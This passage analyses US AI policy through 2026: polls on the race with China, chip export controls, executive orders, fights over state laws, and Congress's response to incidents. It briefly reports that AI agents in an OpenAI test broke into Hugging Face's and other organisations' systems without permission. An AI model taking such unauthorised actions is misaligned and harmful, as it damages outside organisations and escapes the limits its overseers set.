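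The call to stay ahead of China did little to change respondents' answers. Among the articles, Musk's warning was the exception. It reduced agreement with military investment by 27 percent, according to GovAI. Hawking's article warned of the same kind of war but had no comparable effect. The difference may be due to the speakers, the wording or chance, so the Musk result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

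The race frame may still have an effect. Everyone, including the control group, had already read that a race was beginning, so the official's article may have added little. The experiment can't show how people would have answered if nobody had mentioned a race.

Participants also did not see the two policies as alternatives. Support for one was almost unrelated to support for the other (correlation −0.05), even though building more AI weapons could make China less willing to cooperate. GovAI concluded that people who want to warn about an arms race need to explain this conflict.

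A poll by America's New Majority Project, a conservative group, produced a larger change. It asked people which AI policies they preferred, raised the prospect that China would become the world leader, and then asked again. Support for policies that would let Americans develop AI as quickly as possible rose 14 points to 33 percent, still a minority. The poll had no comparison group that answered twice without hearing about China, so some people may have changed their answers because they could tell what the pollsters were interested in.

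The same poll found that 74 percent of Americans did not trust China's Communist Party to comply with an international agreement to limit AI. People who hold this view might support a joint slowdown in principle but oppose a particular treaty unless inspectors could check China's compliance.

### Speed or safety in the polls

Polls can seem to show that Americans put either the race or safety first, depending largely on whether people have to choose between them. In RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), the public appears to share the White House's view. Pew Research Center (2026) found less enthusiasm for American leadership when it asked a year later.

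Other pollsters have asked about competition with China alongside other goals. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) asked people to rate several government priorities. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) asked about both the pace of development and competition with China. Swartz's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) describes a poll by the firm Change Research that made voters choose between AI rules and a lead over China.

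| Poll | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, spring 2025 | 2,000 Americans | How important is it, from 0 to 10, that the US is the world leader in AI? | 72% gave at least 6; 37% gave 10 |
| Pew Research Center, June 2026 | 3,488 adults | How important is it that the US is the world leader in AI? | 43% extremely or very important; 22% not too or not at all |
| Swartz, April 2026 | 2,702 registered voters | Stricter rules, even if the lead may go to China? | A majority chose stricter rules |
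| CBS News, September 2026 | 2,051 adults | Should AI development slow down or stop? Must the US develop AI faster than China? | Slow down, but very few would stop it; most said the US must be faster |
| AP-NORC, September 2026 | 2,140 adults | How important should each of several aims be for the government? | About 80% rated human control and protecting workers highly; about half rated innovation highly |

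The questions in the table are paraphrases. In AP-NORC's poll, slightly under half of adults said competing with countries like China was "extremely" or "very" important, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). Sixty-four percent thought AI was developing too fast, 27 percent at about the right speed, and 8 percent too slowly. Fifty-four percent of Republicans and 76 percent of Democrats said it was developing too fast.

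Human control scored surprisingly high in the poll, given the poor result for existential risk in the message test. The poll took place after the Hugging Face attack, which may have made loss of control seem more real. But the questions also differ. It is easy to agree that people should control AI, and some respondents may have pictured a manager checking a hiring program's decisions rather than a takeover by machines. The message test measured whether a warning would make people act, which is much harder than getting them to agree.

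Change Research's question comes closest to the conflict governments face. Swartz reports that a majority would accept stricter rules "even if it means potentially ceding the lead in AI to China", but his article does not give its size. More Republicans favoured regulation than opposed it. In the firm's March 2025 survey, most voters also wanted to keep America's lead and slow China down. Voters seem to value the lead, but not enough to give up safety rules for it.

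Someone who favours racing could object that "ceding the lead" sounds harmless. Voters might answer differently if told that China would gain a lasting military advantage. The question also leaves out how much safer the rules would make AI, and it assumes the disputed claim that rules could cost America its lead. A better poll would vary how much damage each choice was likely to do and see when people changed their minds.

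Most respondents to the CBS News poll wanted to slow AI down and also to develop it faster than China. These goals seem to conflict, but both would be possible if China slowed down too, or if the United States were far enough ahead to slow down without losing its lead. But in Pew's survey, only 12 percent of Americans thought the United States was ahead in AI, while 36 percent thought China was.

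Interest groups have commissioned polls with similar results. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) reports on one for the Human Artistry Campaign, which represents actors, writers and musicians whose work AI threatens. The campaign has an obvious interest in the result, but the independent polls support it.

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, used a more demanding method called a conjoint experiment. In December 2025, they showed 14,239 people in seven countries pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI. The proposals differed in whether they aimed at safety or innovation, whether governments or companies would be in charge, and whether the rules would be national or international. The researchers combined these features at random so they could estimate how much each one affected people's choices.

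People were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal when it aimed at safety than when it aimed at innovation, roughly four times the effect of either of the other two features. The preference for safety was about as strong for AI in warfare as for AI in workplaces and policing. It was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States and weaker in India. In China the effect was in the same direction but not statistically significant.

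Americans and Chinese also differed from most of the others, who preferred international rules. The Chinese preferred national ones, and Americans had no clear preference. Lundgren and Tallberg think that people in the two leading AI powers may be less willing to share control because of their countries' competitive position. If so, the race may affect opinion on international cooperation more than on safety at home.

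### From public opinion to government priority

If public opinion set government priorities, the US government would presumably have put human control and workers' jobs ahead of competition with China. Lundgren and Tallberg concluded that America's emphasis on innovation and light regulation fitted public preferences worse than the European or Chinese approach, even among Americans. Their survey predates the stricter measures of late 2026, but the gap had existed for some time. In AP-NORC's September poll, only 31 percent of adults approved of how Trump was handling AI.

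One reason for the gap is that people can want something without caring about it enough to change their vote. Trippenbach and colleagues describe a 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries, in which respondents ranked the use of AI below war, climate change and unemployment as a problem. AI had become more important to American voters by the November 2026 elections, but Rob Wiblin, a podcast host who wants stronger regulation, still ranked it only fourth or fifth among the reasons people voted against the government.

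Officials also don't listen to everyone equally. *How Do State Lawmakers Decide What to Prioritize?* (2025), from New York University's CSMaP research centre, reports that state legislators respond to national politicians and to their constituents, and most strongly to constituents who are politically active partisans. The average opinion of all adults may therefore be a poor guide to what legislators hear. In Lundgren and Tallberg's survey, people with high incomes and levels of education and professional or managerial jobs favoured safety less strongly than others did. Officials are more likely to come from this group and to spend time with it.

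Polls are more useful for showing what a government could do without losing much support. On this evidence, an American president could probably require safety tests without angering most voters, including many Republicans, so fear of a backlash is a weak explanation for not regulating.

Unpopularity also does not force a president to change course on AI. AP-NORC found that 23 percent of adults trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21 percent trusted the Republicans more, and 39 percent trusted neither party to do a good job. Voters who dislike the government's AI policy but expect no better from the opposition have little reason to switch parties over it.

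## What the race frame has justified in United States policy

Joe Biden and Donald Trump both set out to beat China in AI but adopted nearly opposite policies. Biden barred American companies from selling China their best chips and required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests. Trump ended the reporting requirement and let Nvidia sell China a chip that Biden's rules had blocked. Belief in a race can't have determined policy by itself, though it may have ruled out some options for both presidents.

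### Withholding chips, then selling them

In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022), Biden's adviser said that computing, including AI, was one of three families of technology that would matter most in the coming decade. The United States had long been content to stay a couple of generations ahead of its rivals in such fields, but Sullivan now wanted as large a lead as possible.

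Three weeks later, in October 2022, the Commerce Department restricted China's access to advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) warned that such chips could be used for weapons of mass destruction, military modernisation and human rights abuses. It did not list AGI as a reason. Some officials behind the controls did worry about AGI. But according to Transformer, the belief that whoever reached it first would gain lasting dominance became popular in Washington after ChatGPT's release, a month after the controls were introduced. That belief therefore better explains why Biden's officials kept tightening the controls than why they introduced them.

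Nvidia designed a slower chip for Chinese customers, just within the limits. Commerce banned that one too in October 2023, and Nvidia designed another, the H20. Trump's officials blocked the H20 in April 2025 and allowed it again in July. In December Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, which has about six times the H20's processing power, if the US government received a quarter of the revenue. A January 2026 Commerce rule requires officials to review each sale and limits China to at most half as many of the chips as American customers receive.

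Officials defended both policies as ways to beat China.

| Question | The case for withholding | The case for selling |
|---|---|---|
| What is the race for? | Reaching AGI first | Supplying the AI that the world uses |
| Why do chips matter? | They train the most capable models | They tie developers to American hardware and software |
| What if China can't buy them? | It falls behind | It builds its own and sells them abroad |
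| What if it can? | It catches up | It stays dependent, and its money pays for American research |
| What counts as winning? | A lead in capability that China can't close | A world that runs on American technology |

The two sides disagree first about how soon AGI will arrive. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, called the idea that it was imminent "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". If he is right, China is not about to reach AGI first, and delaying it by a year or two gains the United States little. Someone who expects AGI by 2028 would see the same delay as decisive.

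They also disagree about what a sale does to Chinese chipmakers. Suppose Chinese factories can make 1 million AI chips a year, each as good as an American one, and Chinese companies want 3 million. If the United States sells them 1 million, the Chinese factories still sell everything they make, and China's supply of new chips doubles to 2 million. If the factories could make all 3 million, the same sale would reduce their sales by a third and leave China's total unchanged.

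In 2025 China was much closer to the first situation. Jeffrey Kessler, whom Trump had put in charge of export controls, told Congress in June that the Chinese company Huawei could make no more than 200,000 advanced AI chips that year. The case for selling gets stronger as Chinese factories expand, but it also depends on China being willing to keep relying on foreign chips. Beijing was funding a domestic chip industry years before Biden's controls, so it has reason to buy foreign chips only until its own are good enough.

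Trump's own officials had accepted much of the case for withholding chips. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), published the same month that Trump allowed H20 sales to China, called for denying advanced computing to foreign adversaries and for new ways to check where exported chips end up. It also called for selling American AI widely, but to countries "willing to join America's AI alliance". These positions are consistent because they treat allies and China differently. Selling the H200 to China departed from that policy by giving a rival the treatment meant for allies.

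Taking a quarter of the revenue for the government does not make the chips safer if they endanger national security, and it makes little sense if the sales help America win. The payment suggests that Trump also saw the chips as an ordinary source of income. Feng attributes the reversal to Trump's wish to sell more American chips abroad.

The race frame could support both policies because "winning" has no fixed meaning, and the two presidents' advisers defined it differently. One adviser, Krishnan, had been a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz.

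### What Biden asked of AI developers

Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, covered all three kinds of threat, but the duties he attached to them differed a good deal.

| Threat | Main duty | Who had to act |
|---|---|---|
| Help with weapons of mass destruction, powerful cyberattacks, models that evade human control | Report training plans, protection against theft and results of safety tests | Developers of the largest models |
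| Foreign hackers who rent American computing power | Report foreign customers who train large models | Cloud companies, once Commerce had issued a rule |
| Orders of DNA for dangerous germs | Buy only from suppliers that screen orders | Laboratories with federal research funding |
| Discrimination | Explain how existing law applies; add safeguards to the government's own AI | Federal agencies |
| Deceptive AI-generated content | Develop guidance on labelling and detection | Commerce Department |
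| Lost or worse jobs | Study the effects; publish principles for employers | Federal agencies, mainly the Labor Department |

The only duty that fell directly on AI developers concerned catastrophic risk, while present harms mostly led to work for government departments. One reason is that a president needs a law behind him to create new obligations for companies. Because catastrophic risk was treated as a defence matter, Biden could use the Defense Production Act, which Congress had passed in 1950 to supply the Korean War. He had no similar law for present harms such as bias.

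The duty was still light. It applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, probably more than anyone had used at the time, or more than 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. A developer that found its model could help someone build a weapon had to tell the government but could release the model anyway.

Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. David Sacks said DeepSeek's R1 model proved Trump right, because it showed how competitive the race was and Biden had held American companies back "without asking whether China would do the same". But DeepSeek released R1 on the day of the revocation, so it can't have been the reason. In its July 2024 platform, the Republican Party had already promised to repeal the order, complaining that Biden had hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas" on AI. That passage did not mention China. The revocation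 is therefore one of the clearer cases of officials using the race to defend something their party had already decided to do.

### Safety measures inside a race plan

The Action Plan opens by saying the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence" and recalling victory in the space race. It promises to remove rules that slow AI companies down, but it also proposes several measures that people worried about catastrophe had wanted for years.

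America's AI Action Plan (2025) acknowledged that technologists often can't explain why a model produced a particular answer. It proposed a research programme, led by the Pentagon's research agency, on interpretability (how models work inside) and on keeping models under control. The stated reason was that commanders can't rely on a system in battle if nobody can predict what it will do. A military that wants to use AI more therefore has a reason to fund research that also reduces the danger of losing control of it.

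The Plan also assigned CAISI, the renamed AI safety institute, to test whether frontier models could help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction. The White House again tied this to rivalry, arguing that because American models were ahead, their dangers were "likely to be a preview" of what adversaries would soon have.

The officials went further on biology. They would require institutions with federal research funding to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen orders and verify customers, and the government would enforce this instead of trusting suppliers' own assurances. This extended a measure from the order Trump had revoked. The requirement had little to do with beating China, but it also placed almost no burden on AI developers.

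| Safety measure | Does the race supply a reason for it? | Treatment in the Action Plan |
|---|---|---|
| Research on understanding and controlling models | Yes: the military needs systems it can rely on | A new research programme |
| Testing for cyber and weapons dangers | Yes: it shows what rivals may soon be able to do | Testing in partnership with developers |
| Protecting models from theft | Yes: it preserves the lead | Help for companies from security agencies |
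| Screening of DNA orders | Little, but it doesn't slow AI down | Mandatory for federally funded research |
| Action on bias and misinformation | No | Removal of both subjects from federal guidance on AI risk |
| Government approval before release | No: it could delay an American model | None |
| International limits on development | Only if the rival accepts them too | None; criticism of "burdensome regulations" from international bodies |

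One row of the table fits the race frame poorly. The officials wanted federal guidance to drop misinformation, climate change and diversity, equity and inclusion, but covering these subjects would not slow the training of a model. Conservative objections to them explain their removal much better than competition with China does.

Most of the measures that fit the race frame produce knowledge or protect American technology, while those that don't fit would require a company to delay a release. Suppose CAISI discovers that an unreleased model can guide an amateur through making a dangerous virus, and a Chinese company is two months behind. The race frame gives officials a good reason to run the test and to want the fault fixed quickly. But if the fix takes six months, the frame also gives them a reason to let the model be released anyway. The Plan did not set out what should happen in such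 a case.

### Overriding the states

While the federal government removed its own AI rules, states were writing new ones. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI as part of Trump's budget bill. Abiri reports that supporters warned the country would lose the AI arms race to China without the ban. Large companies wanted something similar. OpenAI complained about a "patchwork" of state rules, and Google asked for federal law to override state laws on frontier models.

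In July the Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, wanted states to be able to protect children online and protect musicians from AI imitations of their voices. Republican governors objected to losing their powers. The White House and much of the industry supported the race argument, but concerns about present harms and states' rights outweighed it.

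Trump then acted without Congress. In December 2025, again citing a race with adversaries, he signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold broadband money from some states. He also attacked a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination on ideological grounds, saying it might force models to give false answers. The order told his advisers to draft a federal law that would override state rules but spare those on child safety. The White House may have learned from the defeat in the Senate which present harms it could not ignore.

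California shows how much regulation can pass despite talk of a race. In September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, the state's bill on safety tests for powerful models. His main stated objection was that it regulated models by size rather than by use. A year later he signed SB 53, a less demanding law that requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Politicians were talking about China at least as much by then as they had been at the time of the veto.

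### Two directives in June 2026

On 2 June 2026, Trump signed an order asking developers to share certain new models with the government up to 30 days before giving other partners access. Sharing was voluntary, according to *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, a summary by the law firm McDermott. The order also directed security agencies to create a framework for evaluating AI risks.

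Three days later, the White House issued *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), in which Trump promised "a decisive and enduring AI advantage against any and all adversaries". This is close to Bostrom's idea of a decisive strategic advantage. Trump told the military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster and remove unnecessary barriers. He also told them to make sure their systems were "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and gave agencies 120 days to propose standard testing methods.

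The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. People who fear loss of control also want this ability, but the requirement covers only AI that security agencies use. It would not have applied to the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face a month later during a test run by OpenAI.

Trump was also worried about control by suppliers. Under the memorandum, agencies must ensure that no company can switch off a system that troops depend on, or change it without the government's approval. They must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, subject to waivers of up to a year. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The memorandum could make a restriction like this look like a threat to the mission, even if the supplier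 meant it as a safety measure.

Outside readers disagreed about which way policy was moving. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, saw the two directives as a more cautious stance after a period of fairly light restrictions on companies. The privacy group EPIC, in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), saw a loosening of safeguards and thought the memorandum paid only "lip service" to civil liberties. Both can be right, because the government was becoming more careful about what frontier models could do to national security while loosening its control over security agencies' own use of AI. Trump replaced Biden's 2024 memorandum and the accompanying guidance, removing their detailed limits on that use.

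### Where the money went

Budgets for defence and testing differ greatly, and the gap began under Biden. The Pentagon's request for AI more than doubled in three years, as Transformer notes. The other figures below come from the Pentagon's 2026 budget request, the 2022 CHIPS and Science Act, and the statement accompanying Congress's 2024 spending law.

| Purpose | Fiscal year | Amount | What it covers |
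|---|---|---|---|
| Defence AI | 2021 | About $800 million requested | The Pentagon's AI programmes |
| Defence AI | 2024 | $1.8 billion requested | The Pentagon's AI programmes |
| Defence autonomy | 2026 | $13.4 billion requested | Mostly drones and other uncrewed vehicles, with some software |
| Infrastructure | 2022–2026 | $39 billion provided | Incentives to build and expand chip factories in the United States |
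| AI testing body | 2024 | Up to $10 million provided | Setting up the AI Safety Institute, now CAISI |

In 2024 the Pentagon requested about 180 times as much for AI as Congress allowed for the testing institute. The ratio somewhat exaggerates the difference in priority, because weapons cost far more than tests and the Pentagon figure is a request, not money received. It also leaves out other agencies' spending on AI safety research. The chip factories will also make parts for cars and phones. The 2026 figure for autonomy is not comparable with the earlier AI figures, since most of it buys vehicles.

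Even so, $10 million was very little for an office that had to examine the products of companies spending billions. The Biden administration took catastrophic risk seriously enough to put it in an executive order, so hostility to safety can't explain the small sum. Congress had a long-established way to fund defence, while the institute was new and had few supporters.

### Would the rules have fallen anyway?

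Abiri argues that the race has become a general excuse for removing safeguards. He uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that each month gained in the race is worth more to national security than any reduction in risk from oversight. He calls the result "mutually assured deregulation", because if every country reasons this way, all of them end up less safe. As evidence, he cites statements such as Senator Ted Cruz's claim that America would beat China by out-innovating it, not by burdening developers with "European-style regulations".

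The argument is also older than the current AI boom. According to the AI Now Institute, opponents of regulation used the idea of a race to argue against a federal data protection law, a 2022 package of antitrust reforms and an AI accountability bill, all of which failed.

But opponents of a bill use whatever arguments they have, and its defeat doesn't show which one worked. The Federal Trade Commission asked Congress for an online privacy law in 2000, before Chinese AI was a concern, and 25 years later Congress still had not passed a comprehensive one. Business lobbying and disagreement between the parties were enough to prevent it. Abiri himself thinks the belief survives because companies want freedom from oversight and politicians like simple stories. On this account, opponents are motivated by their own interests and use the race as an argument that may persuade people who don't share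 those interests.

The best evidence comes from decisions in which the race frame and commercial interests conflicted. Under Biden, fear of China outweighed Nvidia's interests, but under Trump the version of the race frame that suited the company prevailed. The race frame and commercial interests can also fail when they align, as they did in the fight over state laws. In 2025 Congress passed and Trump signed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. The race frame did not impede the act, presumably because nobody thought it would weaken the United States in its competition with China.

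The race frame therefore seems most effective at blocking rules that would make an American developer delay or withhold a powerful model. Neither president imposed such a rule between October 2022 and June 2026. Biden had a broad safety programme and a party that was not hostile to regulation, yet he required only reports. This is the strongest evidence for Abiri's claim, though Biden's limited legal powers and the weaker models of 2023 would also explain why he went no further.

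## The 2026 incidents and how Washington responded

In the second half of 2026, AI agents broke into real organisations' computers, researchers at a leading AI company warned of human extinction, and the Democrats won both houses of Congress. If vivid events can change a government's priorities, some change should have been visible in this period.

### How an event changes policy

A focusing event is a sudden, visible harm that draws public and official attention to a problem. The political scientist Thomas Birkland developed the idea in *After Disaster* (1997), which traced news coverage and congressional hearings after earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. His definition also requires that the event be fairly rare, that it harm or could harm a particular place or group, and that officials learn of it at about the same time as the public. An event that does little damage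 can still qualify if it reveals that something worse is possible. Afterwards, groups that want change try to keep the event in the news, and groups that prefer existing policy play it down.

John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) explains why attention alone often achieves nothing. Officials must recognise a problem, someone must have a workable proposal ready, and the people in power must be willing to act. These conditions usually develop separately. When they coincide, for example after an election, a "policy window" opens, and it may close within months. Advocates therefore prepare proposals in advance and attach them to whatever problem comes up.

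Oil spills are a good example. Congress argued for more than a decade about who should pay for them, partly because members could not agree on whether a federal law should override stricter state laws. The problem became urgent in March 1989, when the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska. In August 1990 Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act, which left the state laws in place and drew mostly on ideas that were already old.

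Members of Congress disagree about state AI laws in much the same way. The oil law took 17 months. At that pace, a law prompted by the AI incidents of July 2026 would arrive in December 2027, so the lack of one by December 2026 proves little.

### From software flaws to warnings of extinction

In April 2026 people were worried about what Claude Mythos Preview could do. The new Anthropic model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. In May, 35 of the 535 members of Congress signed a letter about such dangers. This was not yet a focusing event in Birkland's sense, because nothing sudden had happened to anyone.

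From July, companies disclosed that AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems without permission. The attack on Hugging Face fits Birkland's definition better, since it was sudden, affected a known company and suggested that something worse could follow. But it hurt nobody, and the details came out over several weeks. It was September before Senator Josh Hawley sent OpenAI 16 questions about the attack and called the test that led to it "reckless", according to LaCasse (2026), in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*.

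Congress reacted more strongly to a resignation. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had left Anthropic after four months and given up his shares, posted a warning about human extinction. Several current employees publicly agreed. Dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats, then called for urgent action, as Solender (2026) reported in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*. Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican, wanted a special session. One senior Democrat told Solender in confidence that people who make extreme predictions usually lose credibility.

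The resignation had more effect than the attack, which is surprising because warnings of extinction had come last in the message test of October 2025. Perhaps Coxon's personal sacrifice made him more believable, and his warning was easier to repeat than an account of a failed security test. The attack came first and may have prepared members to believe him, so nobody can separate the two effects. In *The Congress that could decide AI*, Wiblin thinks these two events did more than anything else to build support in Congress, but he offers no measurement.

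Legislators already had proposals. A June bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, written before the intrusions came to light, would make large developers publish safety frameworks and say whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. It would also override state laws on AI development for three years. Hawley and Senator Richard Blumenthal wanted the Energy Department to test advanced models for dangers that include loss of control. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran wanted powerful models to have a "kill switch" and the Department of Homeland Security to have the power to order a shutdown.

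LaCasse cites sources who said Coxon's resignation was also the main motive for a bill that Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were negotiating. But Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) quotes aides who said the bill built on one that Klobuchar and Thune had already got through a committee in the previous Congress. Both accounts can be true, and together they match what Kingdon's theory predicts, since legislators already had a proposal and then found a new reason to pass it.

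Those in power, however, were unwilling to act. The House had only four working days left before the election, and Speaker Mike Johnson used them for a narrow bill on data centres. He said companies could regulate themselves. Trump called the issue a "hoax". Thom Tillis, a retiring Republican senator, objected to that word, but even he wanted the industry to take the lead. Several senators told Roll Call that their party had not discussed AI regulation in any depth at its policy lunch on 15 September.

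### What the White House did

Trump discussed AI guardrails with Xi Jinping in Beijing in May, but they signed nothing, according to *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026). When Xi visited Washington in September, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to hold talks in November, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Trump was reluctant to go further, saying, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." Trump said Xi liked his term "super intelligence". According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, China's foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording.

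Three days later, technology companies agreed in a voluntary White House accord that internal and external auditors would assess the safety of their models. Trump then announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October. Its leaders are Jay Clayton, the intelligence director; Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. Gulf News' *Trump unveils ‘Super Intelligence Force’ as US races ahead in AI* reports that they answer directly to Trump and his chief of staff. According to Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson*, Kupor used to be a managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz. The investment firm has campaigned against AI regulation.

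The Force has 120 days, until about 1 February 2027, to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on what the government should do. It will also review how the government learns of AI-related hacks and whether the government could respond better with its existing powers. Clayton said that "the risk of not being first is high", according to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026). Mint's *How to ensure that AI disruption doesn’t leave workers behind* notes that his duties include planning for "SI-enabled threats". He is therefore responsible for both keeping America first and dealing with the dangers, and nobody has said which takes priority if they conflict.

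The table lists the main federal steps of the autumn and whom each one obliges to do something.

| Date | Step | Threat named | Instrument | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 September | US–China channel | AI-related incidents | Alerts and regular talks | The two governments, on terms they have not published |
| 29 September | White House accord | Unsafe models | Internal and external auditors | Nobody; it is voluntary |
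| 4 October | Super Intelligence Force | Loss of the American lead; threats that involve AI | A report within 120 days | Federal officials |
| 9 November | Senate vote to advance a data centre bill | Higher power bills | Protection for electricity customers | Nobody unless it becomes law |
| 16 November | New chip restrictions | Chinese access to computing power | Export controls | Companies that sell or rent out advanced chips |
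| 19 November | Agreement in Shenzhen | AI that starts military action on its own | An understanding between two presidents | The two governments, with no announced checks |
| 20 November | "Joint guardrails" with China | AI that may be "too super" | To be negotiated | Nobody yet |

Only the chip restrictions clearly bound companies, and they addressed the threat of strategic loss. This fits the view that Washington acts most readily against a named rival. But the Commerce Department could already restrict exports, whereas compulsory safety tests would probably need a new law, so the government might have acted this way even if its officials feared the dangers of AI models just as much. The Nvidia scandal, which had broken less than three weeks earlier, may also have influenced the decision.

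The table may also understate the government's power over AI developers. Hashim, Irwin and Ford judged that by December its approach amounted to approval before release, although no statute required this. In August the White House had given a few companies an outline of its framework for reviewing new models, without publishing it. LaCasse reports that more than two dozen advocates from the left and right asked to see the details, and that the group Protect Democracy went to court to get them. A company that wants federal contracts might treat a voluntary request as an order. But outsiders can't assess rules they haven't read, and a later president could drop them without a vote in Congress.

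### What came of the November talks

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised expectations for the next meeting with China. In a speech on 10 November, he said the two governments expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, officials had still not said who would staff the alert channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

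Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen for about an hour on 19 November and discussed trade, energy and Iran as well as AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. The main result on AI was an agreement on its military use. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes Bessent's summary that no major military operation should begin "without a human being involved". President Biden and Xi had agreed in 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, so the new agreement extends that principle to other weapons.

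TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The two governments also have to decide which operations count as major. They must define how much a person has to do as well, because an officer with ten seconds to approve an attack planned by a computer is involved but has little control over it.

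The Chinese account was broader. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the state news agency Xinhua, which reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should ensure AI "remains under human control". Unlike the military agreement, that wording could cover civilian models such as those behind the Hugging Face attack.

Trump went further on 20 November, saying that super intelligence might be "too super" and that he and Xi would set up joint guardrails. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he gave no details. He had dismissed such fears two months earlier, but it's harder to tell whether his priorities had changed along with his language. In the same briefing he promised to keep building data centres and to penalise companies that build them abroad, and Bessent said that the military agreement would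 not affect competition. Recent technical outages at home, which had led Trump to replace the White House's cyber director, may have made him more cautious, although KJZZ does not attribute them to AI.

An incident channel and a rule about human involvement in war are among the easiest promises for rivals to make, because neither requires anyone to slow model training. Joint guardrails would be stronger evidence that priorities had changed if they included, for example, a test that American models had to pass before release.

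### The president and Congress

The president and Congress learned of the same incidents, so comparing their responses gives a rough test of how much existing frames matter. Trump and Johnson already saw AI as a race, and both concluded that strict rules would help China. Many members who saw a danger in AI itself concluded that Congress had to act. However, most of those members were Democrats, who could demand laws in an election year with little political risk because Republicans controlled both houses.

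Republicans who called for action are better evidence, since they had to disagree with their own president. Wiblin names Hawley, John Kennedy and Marsha Blackburn as leaders of the push. Hawley also criticizes China and has sought to cut American AI technology off from it, so fear of a rival does not rule out support for regulation.

The election on 3 November gave the Democrats majorities in both houses of Congress. They won at least 259 seats in the House, against 173 for the Republicans, and 56 of the 100 seats in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. But Senate rules let opponents block most bills that have fewer than 60 supporters, so an AI bill backed by every Democrat would still need four Republican senators to pass. The bill would need 11 Republican senators and 31 Republicans in the House to survive a presidential veto, because an override takes two-thirds of each house,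 or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes.

Members may also struggle to agree on who should write the bill. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become Speaker in January, was considering a special committee on AI. Some incoming committee leaders lobbied against it because they did not want to lose influence over AI. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen had backed a joint committee, but on 1 December his colleagues kept Chuck Schumer as their leader. Schumer has not taken a position on the idea.

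AP reported that by early December members were discussing federal safety standards, independent evaluations, compulsory incident reports and kill switches, but had not agreed on whether a federal law should override state rules. That question was becoming more important because California had passed two more AI safety laws, one of which requires the state to designate independent organisations to assess frontier models. Democrats also held 30 governorships after the election, so other states may follow.

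Senator Bernie Sanders said that week that the government should treat AI development as a national emergency. This was another securitising move that its audience had not accepted.

### Counting the members who are worried

In November an amateur tracker, *Where does Congress stand on x-risk?* (Amram, 2026), found that 42 senators and 120 representatives in the next Congress had made statements that took catastrophic risk from AI seriously. Amram had Anthropic's Claude collect and grade the statements, and counted members who received an A or a B. He then checked nearly all the senators' grades and changed a few, but checked the House less thoroughly.

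That is 42 percent of the Senate and about 28 percent of the House. The gap may be partly due to senators getting more press coverage, and so more chances to say something that earns a good grade. Members who worry only in private are not counted, and a member can earn a B with a statement that commits them to nothing. Van Hollen got an A for saying that frontier models "pose risks for all of humanity today", and Schumer got a B, but the grades do not show how either would vote on a particular bill.

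The count also calls for caution because Claude's developer takes part in the debate about AI regulation and Amram himself wants Congress to act, although anyone can check the statements he links to. The January survey found only about 20 members who took AGI seriously, but it used a different question and covered a different Congress. Concern has probably grown a good deal in 2026, but the difference between the two counts doesn't measure how much.

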